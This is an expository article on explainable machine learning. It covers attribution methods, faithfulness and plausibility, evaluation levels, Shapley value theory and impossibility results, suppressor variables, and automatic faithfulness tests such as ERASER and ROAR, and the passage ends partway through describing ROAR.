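# Progress in explainable machine learning: how explanations are evaluated and what accuracy gains show

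## Explaining a model and training with explanations: the difference and the criteria

Explainable machine learning is the branch of computer science concerned with explaining why a machine-learning model gave a particular output. A model is a program that has learned from examples to turn an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output, such as a diagnosis or an answer. Its designers choose the learning procedure, but the rule it learns is stored in its parameters, often many millions of numbers, and nobody can find the reason for an output just by reading them. Researchers call such a model a black box. The field is also called explainable AI (XAI) or interpretable machine learning, and many authors use these terms interchangeably.

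Some models don't need explaining. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) mention ad servers and postal code sorting, where mistakes have minor consequences or long use has shown that the system works. They argue that the need for explanations comes from problems that people cannot state completely. A lender wants a fair model and a clinic wants a safe one, but no score that a computer can maximize fully captures fairness or safety. An explanation lets a person check what the score leaves out.

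Some researchers also use explanations in training, hoping to make the model more accurate. This work uses the same terms as research that tries to find out what a trained model relied on, but it needs different evidence.

### Forms of explanation

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, define an explanation as anything that presents, in terms people can understand, how a model reasons, works internally or behaves, so the definition covers some very different objects.

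Feature attribution gives each input feature a score for its contribution to a prediction. The features may be columns in a table (such as age or blood pressure), words or pixels. For images, researchers overlay the scores on the picture as a heatmap, or saliency map. LIME and SHAP are two widely used attribution methods. LIME makes many small changes to the input, records the model's outputs and fits a simple model to them. The simple model's weights are the scores. SHAP divides the prediction among the features using a rule from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players.

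A rationale is cruder because it only marks part of the input as the grounds for the label, such as the three words that make a film review negative or a box around a tumor. People can produce rationales as easily as models can, which makes them convenient as training data. Reasons can also be written in prose. A language model may write them before or after its answer, and a chain of thought is a series of steps that the model writes on the way to the answer.

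Concept explanations use higher-level properties, such as stripes or wheels, which researchers locate in the model's intermediate computations. Much recent work uses sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a model's internal activity into a large number of features, only a few of them active at once. Researchers must then work out what each feature represents. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) intervenes on such features in the image-processing part of Google's Gemma 3 model and has a language model describe the effect. Across 1,000 features, these descriptions scored substantially better than descriptions produced by changing the model's activity by the same amount in a random direction, so they did depend on the specific feature.

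Other forms of explanation include counterfactuals (the smallest change to an input that would flip the prediction), typical examples, and surrogate models (small, readable models, such as decision trees, that imitate the large one). Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, find no consensus on what constitutes an explanation. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, would call approximations of black boxes summaries of predictions rather than explanations.

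### An X-ray classifier that reads a hospital tag

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest X-rays from several US hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital but only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center. Ranking the pooled X-rays by hospital alone therefore scored 0.861, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A neural network could exploit this difference because it can learn to recognize the hospital. One trained to do so correctly identified 22,050 of 22,062 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. A network trained to detect pneumonia using X-rays from both hospitals scored 0.931 on new X-rays from those two, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

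In a simplified, made-up example, researchers train a classifier to detect pneumonia on X-rays from two hospitals. One hospital treats far more pneumonia patients, and its technicians place a metal tag in the corner of every X-ray. The classifier learns to predict pneumonia from the tag. The tag is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the intended task.

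Method A is a post-hoc method, meaning that it explains a classifier that has already been trained, without changing it. It computes a saliency map for a given film. The map highlights the tag, and the researchers conclude that the tag drove the prediction. Their conclusion is about what this classifier computed from this film. At test time, anybody can compare the new film, the classifier and the map. They can test the conclusion by covering the tag, or pasting it onto a film from the other hospital, and checking whether the prediction changes. If it changes no more than it does when they paste in a random patch, the map was wrong. This test doesn't depend on whether the patient had pneumonia, so a map can be right even if the classifier misdiagnoses every patient.

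DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, ran nearly this experiment. Their saliency maps for COVID-19 classifiers frequently highlighted laterality markers, the small signs on a film that show which side of the body is which. To test whether the classifiers relied on these markers, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative film. The kind of marker common on positive films raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the other kind lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size changed the odds significantly less.

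Method B uses explanations earlier, during training. Doctors outline the lungs on the training films, and the training procedure uses these outlines in addition to the labels. This is called explanation-guided learning. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes one technique, which penalizes the classifier when its own saliency map strays outside the outlines. Suppose that accuracy rises from 85% to 88%. This result supports the claim that training with the outlines yields a more accurate classifier than training without them. The outlines are an auxiliary training signal. At test time, the classifier receives a film without outlines and returns a label, and it may never show anyone an explanation. The claim would fail if the gain vanished when the researchers trained both versions again several times, and a test at a third hospital would show whether the gain holds beyond the two that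 supplied the films. The claim that accuracy rose because the outlines show where the lungs are is stronger, and it needs a control explanation, such as outlines in random places. If these help just as much, the gain did not depend on what the doctors' outlines showed.

The methods also explain different things. In *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, Hase and Bansal (2021) study explanations as training data, using the word to mean whatever a person would reply when asked why a data point has its label. A doctor who marks a clouded lung gives this kind of explanation. It is about the patient and can be given before the classifier exists, whereas Method A's map is about the classifier. Rudin likewise distinguishes understanding how a model works from understanding how the world works.

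Some uses of explanations in training require explanations at test time. In Hase and Bansal's scheme, an explanation can serve as an extra output that the model learns to produce, as a constraint on which models the training can arrive at (as in Method B), or as part of the model's input. When explanations are inputs, new films need them too, and they can give the label away. A doctor who must first outline the pneumonia on each new film has already made the diagnosis. Hase and Bansal warn that the work people put into such labeling could be mistaken for an improvement in the model.

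A single paper can do both. *A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* (2024) gives explanation-guided learning two possible aims, better interpretability and better performance. In the X-ray case, researchers might report that accuracy rose by three points and that the saliency maps now fall on the lungs, and conclude that the classifier relies on the lungs. The accuracy figures support only the claim about accuracy. The maps are weak evidence that the classifier relies on the lungs, because the training directly pushed them there. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of evaluation methods, raise a similar worry about explanation methods that optimize the same measure later used to evaluate them.

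The tag test is still necessary. If the prediction changes with the tag, the accuracy gain is still real, but the claim about the lungs is wrong. A classifier that has stopped using the tag may even lose accuracy on films from the same two hospitals, because the tag was useful there. Zech and colleagues produced the opposite effect by sampling training films so that one hospital had roughly ten times the pneumonia rate of the other. Scores on new films from those hospitals were higher than with a balanced sample, but the advantage did not carry over to Indiana.

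### Faithfulness and plausibility

Researchers judge explanations of a model by two main criteria, which are easy to confuse. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people. Other papers use "fidelity" or "correctness" for faithfulness, and "persuasiveness" or "coherence" for plausibility.

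An explanation can be faithful without being plausible, or the reverse. The map that highlights the tag is faithful because the classifier does use the tag, but a radiologist would find it absurd. A text generator trained on radiologists' reports might instead explain the same classifier's prediction by describing a clouded area in the lower left lung. The radiologist would find this plausible, and it may even be true of the patient, but the classifier never used that area. Jacovi and Goldberg discuss such a generator and note that training on human explanations makes its output plausible but does not guarantee that it is faithful. They suggest that the worst case may be a judge seeing a prediction that a defendant will reoffend together with a convincing but false explanation.

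Inspecting a heatmap by eye does not show whether the model and the explanation method are sound. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that a strange heatmap may mean that either one is flawed, and that a sensible-looking one may come from two flaws that hide each other. Jacovi and Goldberg would therefore keep human judgment out of tests of faithfulness.

Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge a gap in their definition. There is no standard account of what a model's reasoning process is, so researchers cannot compare an explanation with it directly. In practice they fill the gap with assumptions, often without stating them. One is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The X-ray case shows how strong this assumption is. A classifier that relies on the tag and one that relies on the lungs could agree on most films from the two hospitals, and clearly disagree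 only once somebody swaps the tags. A related assumption is that a single model decides similar cases similarly if and only if its reasoning about them is similar. Tests of heatmaps usually also assume that each part of the input contributes independently of the others. Jacovi and Goldberg describe these assumptions without endorsing them.

Rudin gives an example of how a surrogate model can match the original model's outputs but misdescribe how it computes them. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history, and do not explicitly use race. Because age and criminal history correlate with race in the available data, a surrogate that predicts from race could match such a model's outputs fairly well.

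Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Rudin argues that a perfectly faithful explanation would equal the model and make the model unnecessary. Any other explanation is wrong somewhere, and if a tenth of explanations are wrong and nobody knows which tenth, one cannot trust any of them. Jacovi and Goldberg also observe that explanations are approximations that lose information, but their conclusion is milder. They think researchers should measure how faithful a method is for particular models and inputs, then ask whether that is enough for the purpose. This milder standard seems sufficient for the X-ray classifier. A hospital that wants to know whether the tag matters doesn't need an explanation of everything else, provided it can check the answer.

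### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim classify evaluations of explanations by who takes part and what task they do. In application-grounded evaluation, experts perform the real task. For example, radiologists diagnose patients with and without saliency maps, and the researchers count the errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask for a demanding baseline, which is how much an explanation from another person would have helped. Such studies are slow and expensive, but they directly test performance on the task the system is meant for.

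Human-grounded evaluation uses lay people and simplified tasks. Participants may choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an input and an explanation, or name a change to the input that would change the output. In the prediction task, they try to match the model's output even when it is wrong, and their success measures the explanation's simulatability. Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people and instead computes a proxy for quality, such as the number of features in an explanation or how far the prediction falls when the highlighted pixels are removed. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this is most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the proxy, though they also allow it for immature methods and where human experiments would be unethical.

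The levels run from specific and demanding to general and easy to run, but success at the top level does not imply success at the levels below it. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust answers that come with highlighted punctuation, and they perform better, but the highlights do not show what the model relied on. Doshi-Velez and Kim's general rule is that the evaluation should match the claimed contribution, so the users' improvement supports a claim that the highlights are useful but not that they are faithful to the model.

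Moshkovitz and colleagues complain that researchers treat the levels separately and optimize automatic scores without checking whether they correlate with any benefit to users. They propose treating each automatic score as a hypothesis about a particular task, which an experiment with people can test.

### Lists of properties

People want more from an explanation than faithfulness and plausibility. Nauta and colleagues collected twelve properties from the conceptual literature, which concern an explanation's content, its presentation or its user. Dembinsky and colleagues sorted the metrics they found in 362 publications into 41 groups and linked these to seven requirements. The two lists overlap a good deal, although the names differ. Five properties matter most for the experiments on explanations.

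| Property | Nauta and colleagues | Dembinsky and colleagues | In the X-ray case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Correctness | Part of fidelity | The map marks the tag, and the classifier does use the tag |
| Completeness | Completeness | Part of fidelity | The map also marks whatever else the classifier uses, e.g. the position of the shoulders |
| Stability | Continuity, consistency | Continuity, consistency | A slightly brighter copy of the film yields nearly the same map, and a second run on the same film yields the same map |
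| Compactness | Compactness | Parsimony | The map marks a small region instead of half the film |
| Contrast | Contrastivity | Part of plausibility | The map for "pneumonia" differs from the map for "healthy" |

Correctness is another name for faithfulness. Nauta and colleagues distinguish it ("nothing but the truth") from completeness ("the whole truth"). Dembinsky and colleagues merge the two properties because tests can hardly separate them in practice, and because an explanation misrepresents the model whether it omits a relevant feature or adds an irrelevant one. Some of the properties conflict. For example, a complete explanation of a large network would be too long to read, so making it compact means leaving something out.

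Contrast is the least obvious entry in the table. Rudin shows two saliency maps for a photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. Such a map shows which parts of the image the network uses, but not why it chose one label over the other. Rudin notes that authors often print only the map for the correct label, which hides this limitation.

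Neither list includes task accuracy. Nauta and colleagues leave out measures that evaluate the predictive model because their review concerns the quality of explanations, and Dembinsky and colleagues likewise consider only properties of the explanation. By either standard, the three points of accuracy that Method B gained in the X-ray case describe the classifier and do not count toward the quality of any explanation.

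### Four meanings of progress

Moshkovitz and colleagues observe that in deep learning generally, rising benchmark performance made it clear to everyone that the methods were improving. They find no comparably clear signal for explanations. Part of the difficulty is that people in this field use "progress" to mean at least four different things.

For Jacovi and Goldberg, progress would mean more accurate explanations of models, and one would look for it in tests of faithfulness. In the X-ray case, a better method finds the tag more reliably when the classifier uses it and leaves it unmarked when the classifier does not.

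Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to measure whether explanations improve people's performance in debugging, auditing or decision-making, not whether users find them satisfying. The relevant measure here is the radiologists' error rate, or the number of faulty classifiers that a hospital catches before buying them.

Progress can also mean better models. *MEGL* (2024), a paper on training with both visual and textual explanations, lists methods that use explanations to improve a network's performance, including supervision of saliency maps for images and of important words for text. The measure of this progress is the classifier's accuracy, as in Method B.

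Rudin, finally, wants models that need no separate explanation. Rudin calls a model interpretable if its form is constrained, e.g. to a handful of rules or a short sum of meaningful terms, so that a person can follow the calculation. The main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that takes more than 130 factors and that US courts use to estimate the risk of rearrest. A list of three rules about age and past crimes predicts rearrest about as accurately. Rudin denies that accuracy and interpretability must trade off, at least for data with meaningful features, and proposes that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision without showing that no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates the proposal and adds that a black box would rarely, if ever, meet this requirement.

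Jacovi and Goldberg accept the aim but argue that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs testing like any other. They point to attention weights, numbers inside a language model that control how much it draws on each word. Researchers took these for built-in explanations until experiments cast doubt on them. Moshkovitz and colleagues, including Rudin, prefer interpretable models where these are feasible, but concede that large language models and many other modern systems have no known interpretable design, so post-hoc methods are often the only tools available.

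## What can be proved about explanations

A theorem about an explanation method holds for every model that meets its conditions, whereas an experiment shows only how the method behaved on the models and datasets tested. But a theorem covers only the property it states, and the person reading an explanation often wants to know something else. SHAP scores, for example, satisfy several exact mathematical properties, and people still misread them.

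### Shapley values

SHAP's rule for dividing a payout comes from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who published it in 1953. In SHAP, the players are the d features of an input. A value function v gives a number for every set S of features, namely the model's output when only those features are available. The score of feature j is

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all sets S that leave out j, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the change in output when feature j joins S. The first bracket weights these changes so that φⱼ is the average change over all orders in which the features could join.

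Shapley's rule is the only one that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency, or completeness: the scores add up to the output with all features minus the output with none.
- Symmetry: two features get the same score if they change the value equally whichever set they join.
- Null player: a feature that never changes the value gets zero.
- Additivity: the scores for the sum of two value functions are the sums of their separate scores.

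The proof starts from a given value function. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) point out in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that getting from a model to a value function takes a further choice. Most models need a value for every feature, so the analyst has to decide what to fill in for the missing ones. Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe three common options in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. The analyst can use the values of a fixed reference input, called the baseline; average over values drawn from the data regardless of the features that are present (the interventional version); or average only over values that occur together with those features (the conditional version). The interventional and conditional versions generally give different scores when features depend on each other, so two analysts can satisfy all four axioms and still report different scores for the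 same prediction.

### A calculation by hand

For the model f = x₁ × x₂, with input x₁ = 4, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of 0 for both features, the output is 12. v is 12 when both features are available and 0 otherwise, because a missing feature is set to 0 and makes the product 0. x₁ adds 0 if it joins first and 12 if it joins second, so its score is the average, 6. The same calculation gives x₂ a score of 6, and the two scores add up to 12, as efficiency requires.

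They do not show how the output changes when one feature changes. Raising x₁ by one raises the output by 3, and raising x₂ by one raises it by 4. Setting x₁ to zero removes all 12 points instead of 6.

If the baseline is instead x₁ = 6, x₂ = 1, where the output is 6, the score of x₁ becomes −4 and that of x₂ becomes 10. These again add up correctly, to 12 − 6. The model and input are unchanged, and raising x₁ still raises the output, but the score of x₁ is negative because its value, 4, is less than the baseline's 6. The sign of the score therefore doesn't show what a further increase in x₁ would do.

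A different model can have the same output and scores as f but respond in the opposite direction to a change in x₁. Let h = a(x₁) + 2x₂, where a climbs from 0 to 8 as x₁ goes from 0 to 2 and then falls by 1 for each further unit. At the same input, a(4) is 6 and 2x₂ is 6, so the output is 12. With the baseline at zero, the scores are 6 and 6, as for f, but raising x₁ by one lowers h by 1. Someone who sees only the output and the scores therefore cannot tell whether increasing x₁ would raise or lower the output.

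### The impossibility theorems

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove that such pairs of models exist very generally. Their theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a path from the baseline to the input.

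The theorem also requires the class of possible models to be rich enough to combine any behavior of interest near the input with simple piecewise linear behavior elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition. The baseline must include values outside the neighborhood the user is asking about.

A user may want to know which of two behaviors the model has near the input, for example whether its output rises or falls with income, and may apply any decision rule to the scores to decide. For each behavior, the worst case is the lowest probability of a correct answer among all models with that behavior. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the two worst-case probabilities add up to at most 1, the total a user gets by ignoring the scores and tossing a coin. The function a above shows why. For a one-feature function, completeness fixes the score as the output at the input minus the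 average output at the baseline. Changing the function away from the input can therefore produce any score without changing its behavior near the input.

The theorem covers two tasks for which people use attributions. One is recourse, or telling a rejected loan applicant which way to change a feature. The other is checking whether a model's output depends on something irrelevant, such as a watermark on an X-ray. For very small changes to the input, the model's plain gradient (its slope at the input) is guaranteed to work for the second task, while SHAP and Integrated Gradients are not.

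This result shows that the inference from the scores to the model's behavior fails. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) incorrectly summarizes it as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but SHAP has both.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so the scores might still be informative about the networks people train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but every method was close to guessing on images. The experiments show that the problem occurs outside specially constructed examples, but the networks were small by current standards, so the results don't show how common it is in larger models.

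To get around this problem, Bilodeau and colleagues also suggest defining the question precisely and then querying the model. Suppose a user wants to know whether a 5% change in ten watermark pixels can move a model's output by more than 1%. If the output cannot change faster than the input, about 20,000 random queries detect such a reaction more than 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm. For a single pixel, their formula gives a 92% detection rate after five queries, but the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features. Covering the hospital tag on an X-ray, or pasting it onto another film, is a query of the same kind, but this test needs far fewer queries because the researchers have one specific change in mind.

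### What later theorems add

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) extend the negative results to other methods and show what would make explanations informative. They start with all the models a user considers possible, keep those that match the prediction at one input, and then keep only those that would also have received the same explanation. The explanation is informative if, on some random samples of other inputs, the remaining models can no longer produce every pattern of predictions that was possible before the explanation was used to rule models out.

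SHAP fails this test for decision trees of unlimited depth. The SHAP scores at an input depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs at points that share at least one feature value with that input. A deep enough tree can put those points in their own tiny branches and predict anything on a finite sample of other points. Collecting more explanations does not help, since the proof covers any finite number of them. SHAP becomes informative if the user knows a limit on the tree's depth. Gradients also become informative given a known limit on how fast the model's slope can change.

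Every real tree has a finite depth, so in practice whoever provides the explanation should also state how complex the model is. Even then the guarantee is weak, because an explanation counts as informative if it rules out a single pattern of predictions, however unimportant. Günther and colleagues call this property necessary but by no means sufficient.

A stronger guarantee is possible for the narrower question of which features can be safely dropped. Scientists often average the absolute SHAP scores over a dataset and drop the features with low averages. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) constructed a model whose output clearly depends on a feature, although that feature's scores are zero at every data point. This can happen because interventional SHAP also runs the model on combinations of values that never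 occur in the data, and the model's outputs there can cancel the feature's effect. Shuffling each column of the data table separately before computing the scores solves this problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that a small average then means the feature has little effect on the model's output.

Caraker and colleagues prove that when some features are strongly correlated, no ranking of features by importance can be faithful to each model, stable across retrained models and complete, meaning free of ties. For example, if applicants' income and debt-to-income ratio are strongly correlated, one model may rely mostly on income, and retraining with a different random seed can produce an equally good model that relies mostly on the debt ratio. A faithful ranking without ties must put income first for one model and the debt ratio first for the other, so it cannot be the same for both. They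 checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies proofs, and found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They recommend averaging SHAP scores over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties.

The proof assumes only that such pairs of models exist. But if two models rely on different features, faithful explanations of them should differ. The theorem is a good reason to distrust claims about the most important feature in a dataset when those claims are based on a single model, but it does not count against a ranking that describes only that model.

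### Suppressor variables

A score can be misleading about the data even when the only model is perfectly accurate. Suppose an instrument's reading x₁ is interference plus a signal that is +1 for sick patients and −1 for healthy ones. A second sensor, x₂, measures only the interference. The interference averages zero and is unrelated to illness, so x₂ by itself is useless for diagnosis. Yet the best model is f = x₁ − x₂, which removes the interference and recovers the signal exactly. A feature like x₂, which improves predictions without being predictive on its own, is called a suppressor variable.

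For a linear model, the interventional SHAP score of a feature is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. Here are the scores for two patients whose readings both contain an interference of 3:

| Patient | x₁ | x₂ | Output | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | −3 |
| Healthy | 2 | 3 | −1 | 2 | −3 |

For the healthy patient, x₂ has the larger absolute score, and a doctor might conclude that a high x₂ is a sign of health. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) analyzes a more general version of this example and derives formulas for many explanation methods. Gradients, LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals all give the suppressor some importance. Its weight can be more than twice that of the informative feature.

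In *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024), Haufe, Wilming and colleagues regard such scores as errors. They argue that people who use attributions to check a model or make discoveries assume that an important feature is statistically associated with the label. Their example is a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a good model may use age to correct for this. Telling a doctor that age was important would then wrongly suggest that age is a risk factor.

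The opposite view is that the score correctly describes the model. Replacing x₂ with its average, 0, changes the healthy patient's output from −1 to 2 and makes the diagnosis wrong, so the model needs x₂. Chen and colleagues call such attributions "true to the model" and recommend them for a rejected loan applicant, who wants to know how the bank's model works. For a biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response, they prefer conditional SHAP, which is "true to the data" and shares credit among correlated features. In one of their examples, it gives credit to body mass index even though the model never receives it as an input. But Wilming and colleagues show that conditional SHAP also gives the suppressor a nonzero score, so it does not solve the suppressor problem.

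Both views seem correct insofar as they answer different questions. Even the statement "the model uses x₂" is ambiguous. Changing only x₂ in the input changes the output, but if the interference rises from 3 to 5, both sensors rise by 2 and the output stays the same.

Some methods do give the suppressor zero. One, Pattern, scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output, which in this example is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. But measures that consider one feature at a time miss interactions, as *cc-Shapley* (2026) notes. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are independent, each is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the label is their product. Each feature alone is unrelated to the label, although together they determine it. Pattern would give both zero, and neither would count as important under a strict reading of the requirement that important features be associated with the label.

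Suppressors also make shortcuts harder to identify. *Feature salience* (2026) points out that a watermark can be a suppressor, and that attribution alone cannot distinguish this from shortcut learning. For example, a hospital tag on an X-ray might indicate a scanner that produces darker films, and a classifier could use the tag to correct for brightness. Pasting the tag onto another film would then change the prediction even if the tag were unrelated to pneumonia. To tell the two cases apart, researchers also need to check whether the rate of pneumonia in the training data differs between films with and without the tag.

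### Defining a correct explanation

Haufe and colleagues trace these disputes to researchers' habit of designing an algorithm first and then looking for uses. LIME's inventors, for instance, never defined which features it ought to highlight, so its output became the definition of importance. Axioms do not replace such a definition. Haufe and colleagues consider them useful sanity checks, but a method can satisfy a list of axioms without its scores correctly answering any particular question. The choice of axioms is also open to dispute. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) rejects completeness as too restrictive, keeps linearity, and builds up its scores from very simple functions whose explanation seems uncontroversial.

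Haufe and colleagues would instead first ask what users need to know and state that need as a formal problem, then design a method and test it by proof and on data with known answers. The formal problem should include the distribution of the data, since many methods tacitly assume that features are independent. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, prove that when features are independent, adding up partial dependence curves, which plot the average prediction against one feature, gives the best additive summary of a model. Moshkovitz and colleagues also want definitions to come before methods, and found formal definitions of the goal in only 11% of the papers they surveyed. They acknowledge the objection that foundational work may take years, while quick experiments help practitioners now.

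A formal definition can still be the wrong one. Haufe and colleagues concede that one can't readily prove that a definition matches what people meant, and suggest that experts from several fields agree on it with the people affected. In their example of a hiring model, a regulator wants to know whether sex or race unduly affects decisions. A large score for sex doesn't show this, because the model may be using sex only to remove its influence on another feature. A developer who wants to delete unused inputs has a simpler question, which the theorem about shuffled columns answers. A rejected loan applicant may want to know how much income contributed to the decision, or how much more income would reverse it, so one has to ask the applicant which they mean.

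## Automatic tests: removing features, randomizing models and planting known answers

In the X-ray example, the researchers could check the saliency map because they suspected the tag and knew to cover it. People who compute attributions often don't know what to suspect, and anyone comparing twenty attribution methods on thousands of images can't design a separate experiment for each case. Automatic tests of faithfulness apply one fixed procedure to every case. Each test relies on its own assumption about what would happen if the explanation were faithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that conclusions about faithfulness can therefore vary across tasks and models.

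### Removing features

The simplest assumption is that a prediction should change when the features behind it are removed. In a deletion test, the researcher replaces the pixels of an image with a neutral value such as gray, highest score first, and records the model's confidence in its original label after each step. These values form the deletion curve. A good ranking makes the curve fall early, so a smaller area under it is better. An insertion test starts with a blank or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order, and a larger area under the curve is better.

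For text, researchers more often remove all the highlighted words at once. Let f(x) be the model's confidence in its predicted label for the input x, let e be the highlighted words alone, and let x∖e be the input without them. Then

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x∖e)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(e)

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are two scores from ERASER, a benchmark for text models. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explainable language models, describes them as widely adopted. Comprehensiveness is high if the model loses confidence without the words the explanation highlights. Sufficiency is close to zero if those words alone are enough for the prediction, so lower is better. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) reverses the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better for both.

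Suppose that a classifier reads the four-word review "superb acting, moving story", and that an attribution method ranks the words in the order superb, moving, acting, story. These are made-up confidences:

| Words the classifier receives | Confidence in "positive" |
|---|---|
| superb, acting, moving, story | 0.90 |
| acting, moving, story | 0.70 |
| acting, story | 0.40 |
| story | 0.45 |
| none | 0.50 |
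| superb | 0.75 |
| superb, moving | 0.85 |
| superb, acting, moving | 0.90 |

Deleting the words in order gives 0.90, 0.70, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.50. The average, a simple stand-in for the area under the curve, is 0.59. Inserting them gives 0.50, 0.75, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.90, with an average of 0.78. If the explanation highlights "superb" and "moving", comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. The opposite ranking, which puts "story" and "acting" on top, gives 0.78 for deletion, 0.59 for insertion, 0.05 for comprehensiveness and 0.50 for sufficiency, so the first ranking is better on all four scores.

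Oddly, the classifier in the table is less confident about "acting, story" than about an empty review, although neither word is negative. It may have learned to treat these words as slightly bad signs, or it may respond erratically to a two-word fragment because it learned from whole reviews. The test can't distinguish these possibilities, and the same problem affects every score that depends on removing features.

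Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large the problem can be on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average color. A network trained on intact photographs labeled 76.68% of intact test images correctly but only 0.5% of the damaged ones. Networks trained from scratch on damaged photographs labeled 63.53% of damaged test images correctly. Most of the information needed for the label therefore remained, and most of the original network's drop in accuracy came from the unfamiliar look of the images.

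They also built a dataset with 16 features, only 4 of which were related to the label, and tested the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 useless features first. Accuracy still fell quickly as they removed these features, so even this ranking looked informative.

Faithfulness scores also depend on settings such as the replacement value and the order of removal, according to Seth and Sankarapu (2025) in *Bridging the Gap in XAI*. Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2024), in *Developing Guidelines for Functionally-Grounded Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence using Tabular Data*, report that results on tabular data often change with the settings, and warn that a result may then reflect the evaluation method instead of the explanation's quality.

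### Raising the scores without changing the explanations

A model that can tell a fragment from a whole text can treat the two differently, and Hsia and colleagues used this to raise ERASER scores on purpose. They trained a second network, the case detector, to identify whether an input was an ordinary text, the highlighted words alone or the text without them. They then added a wrapper that passes ordinary texts to the original classifier unchanged. The wrapper outputs full confidence in the predicted label if the detector identifies the input as highlighted words alone, and zero confidence in that label if it identifies a text with those words removed.

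On ordinary film reviews, the wrapped classifier gives the same predictions and explanations as before. But comprehensiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.89 for highlights based on attention weights and from 0.38 to 0.82 for LIME. Even randomly chosen highlights rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above LIME's score without the wrapper. Comprehensiveness minus sufficiency can be at most 1. Its average rose from 0.14 to 0.78 on the film reviews and from 0.05 to 0.88 on a set of yes-or-no questions.

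The scores are correct for the wrapped classifier, since its confidence does vanish when the highlighted words are removed. But a user learns nothing more about why the classifier rated a particular review as positive. The experiment shows that scores can rise without the explanations improving, which matters most when developers train or select models for high scores. It does not show that published scores are inflated in this way.

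One proposed remedy is to add randomly masked texts to the training data so that the fragments are familiar to the model. EVAL-X, another set of metrics, does this with a separate evaluator model, which predicts the label from the highlighted words alone. This should catch explanations that merely encode the answer, for example by highlighting a period whenever the prediction is positive and a comma whenever it is negative. But Hsia and colleagues found two simple ways of encoding the label that still received optimal scores. EVAL-X also doesn't use the model being explained when it evaluates whether the highlights justify the label.

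### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed a different remedy, called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It works as follows:

1. Train a network on the original images, and compute a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring pixels, e.g. the top 30%, with the average color.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training images.
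4. Measure the new networks' accuracy on the altered test images.

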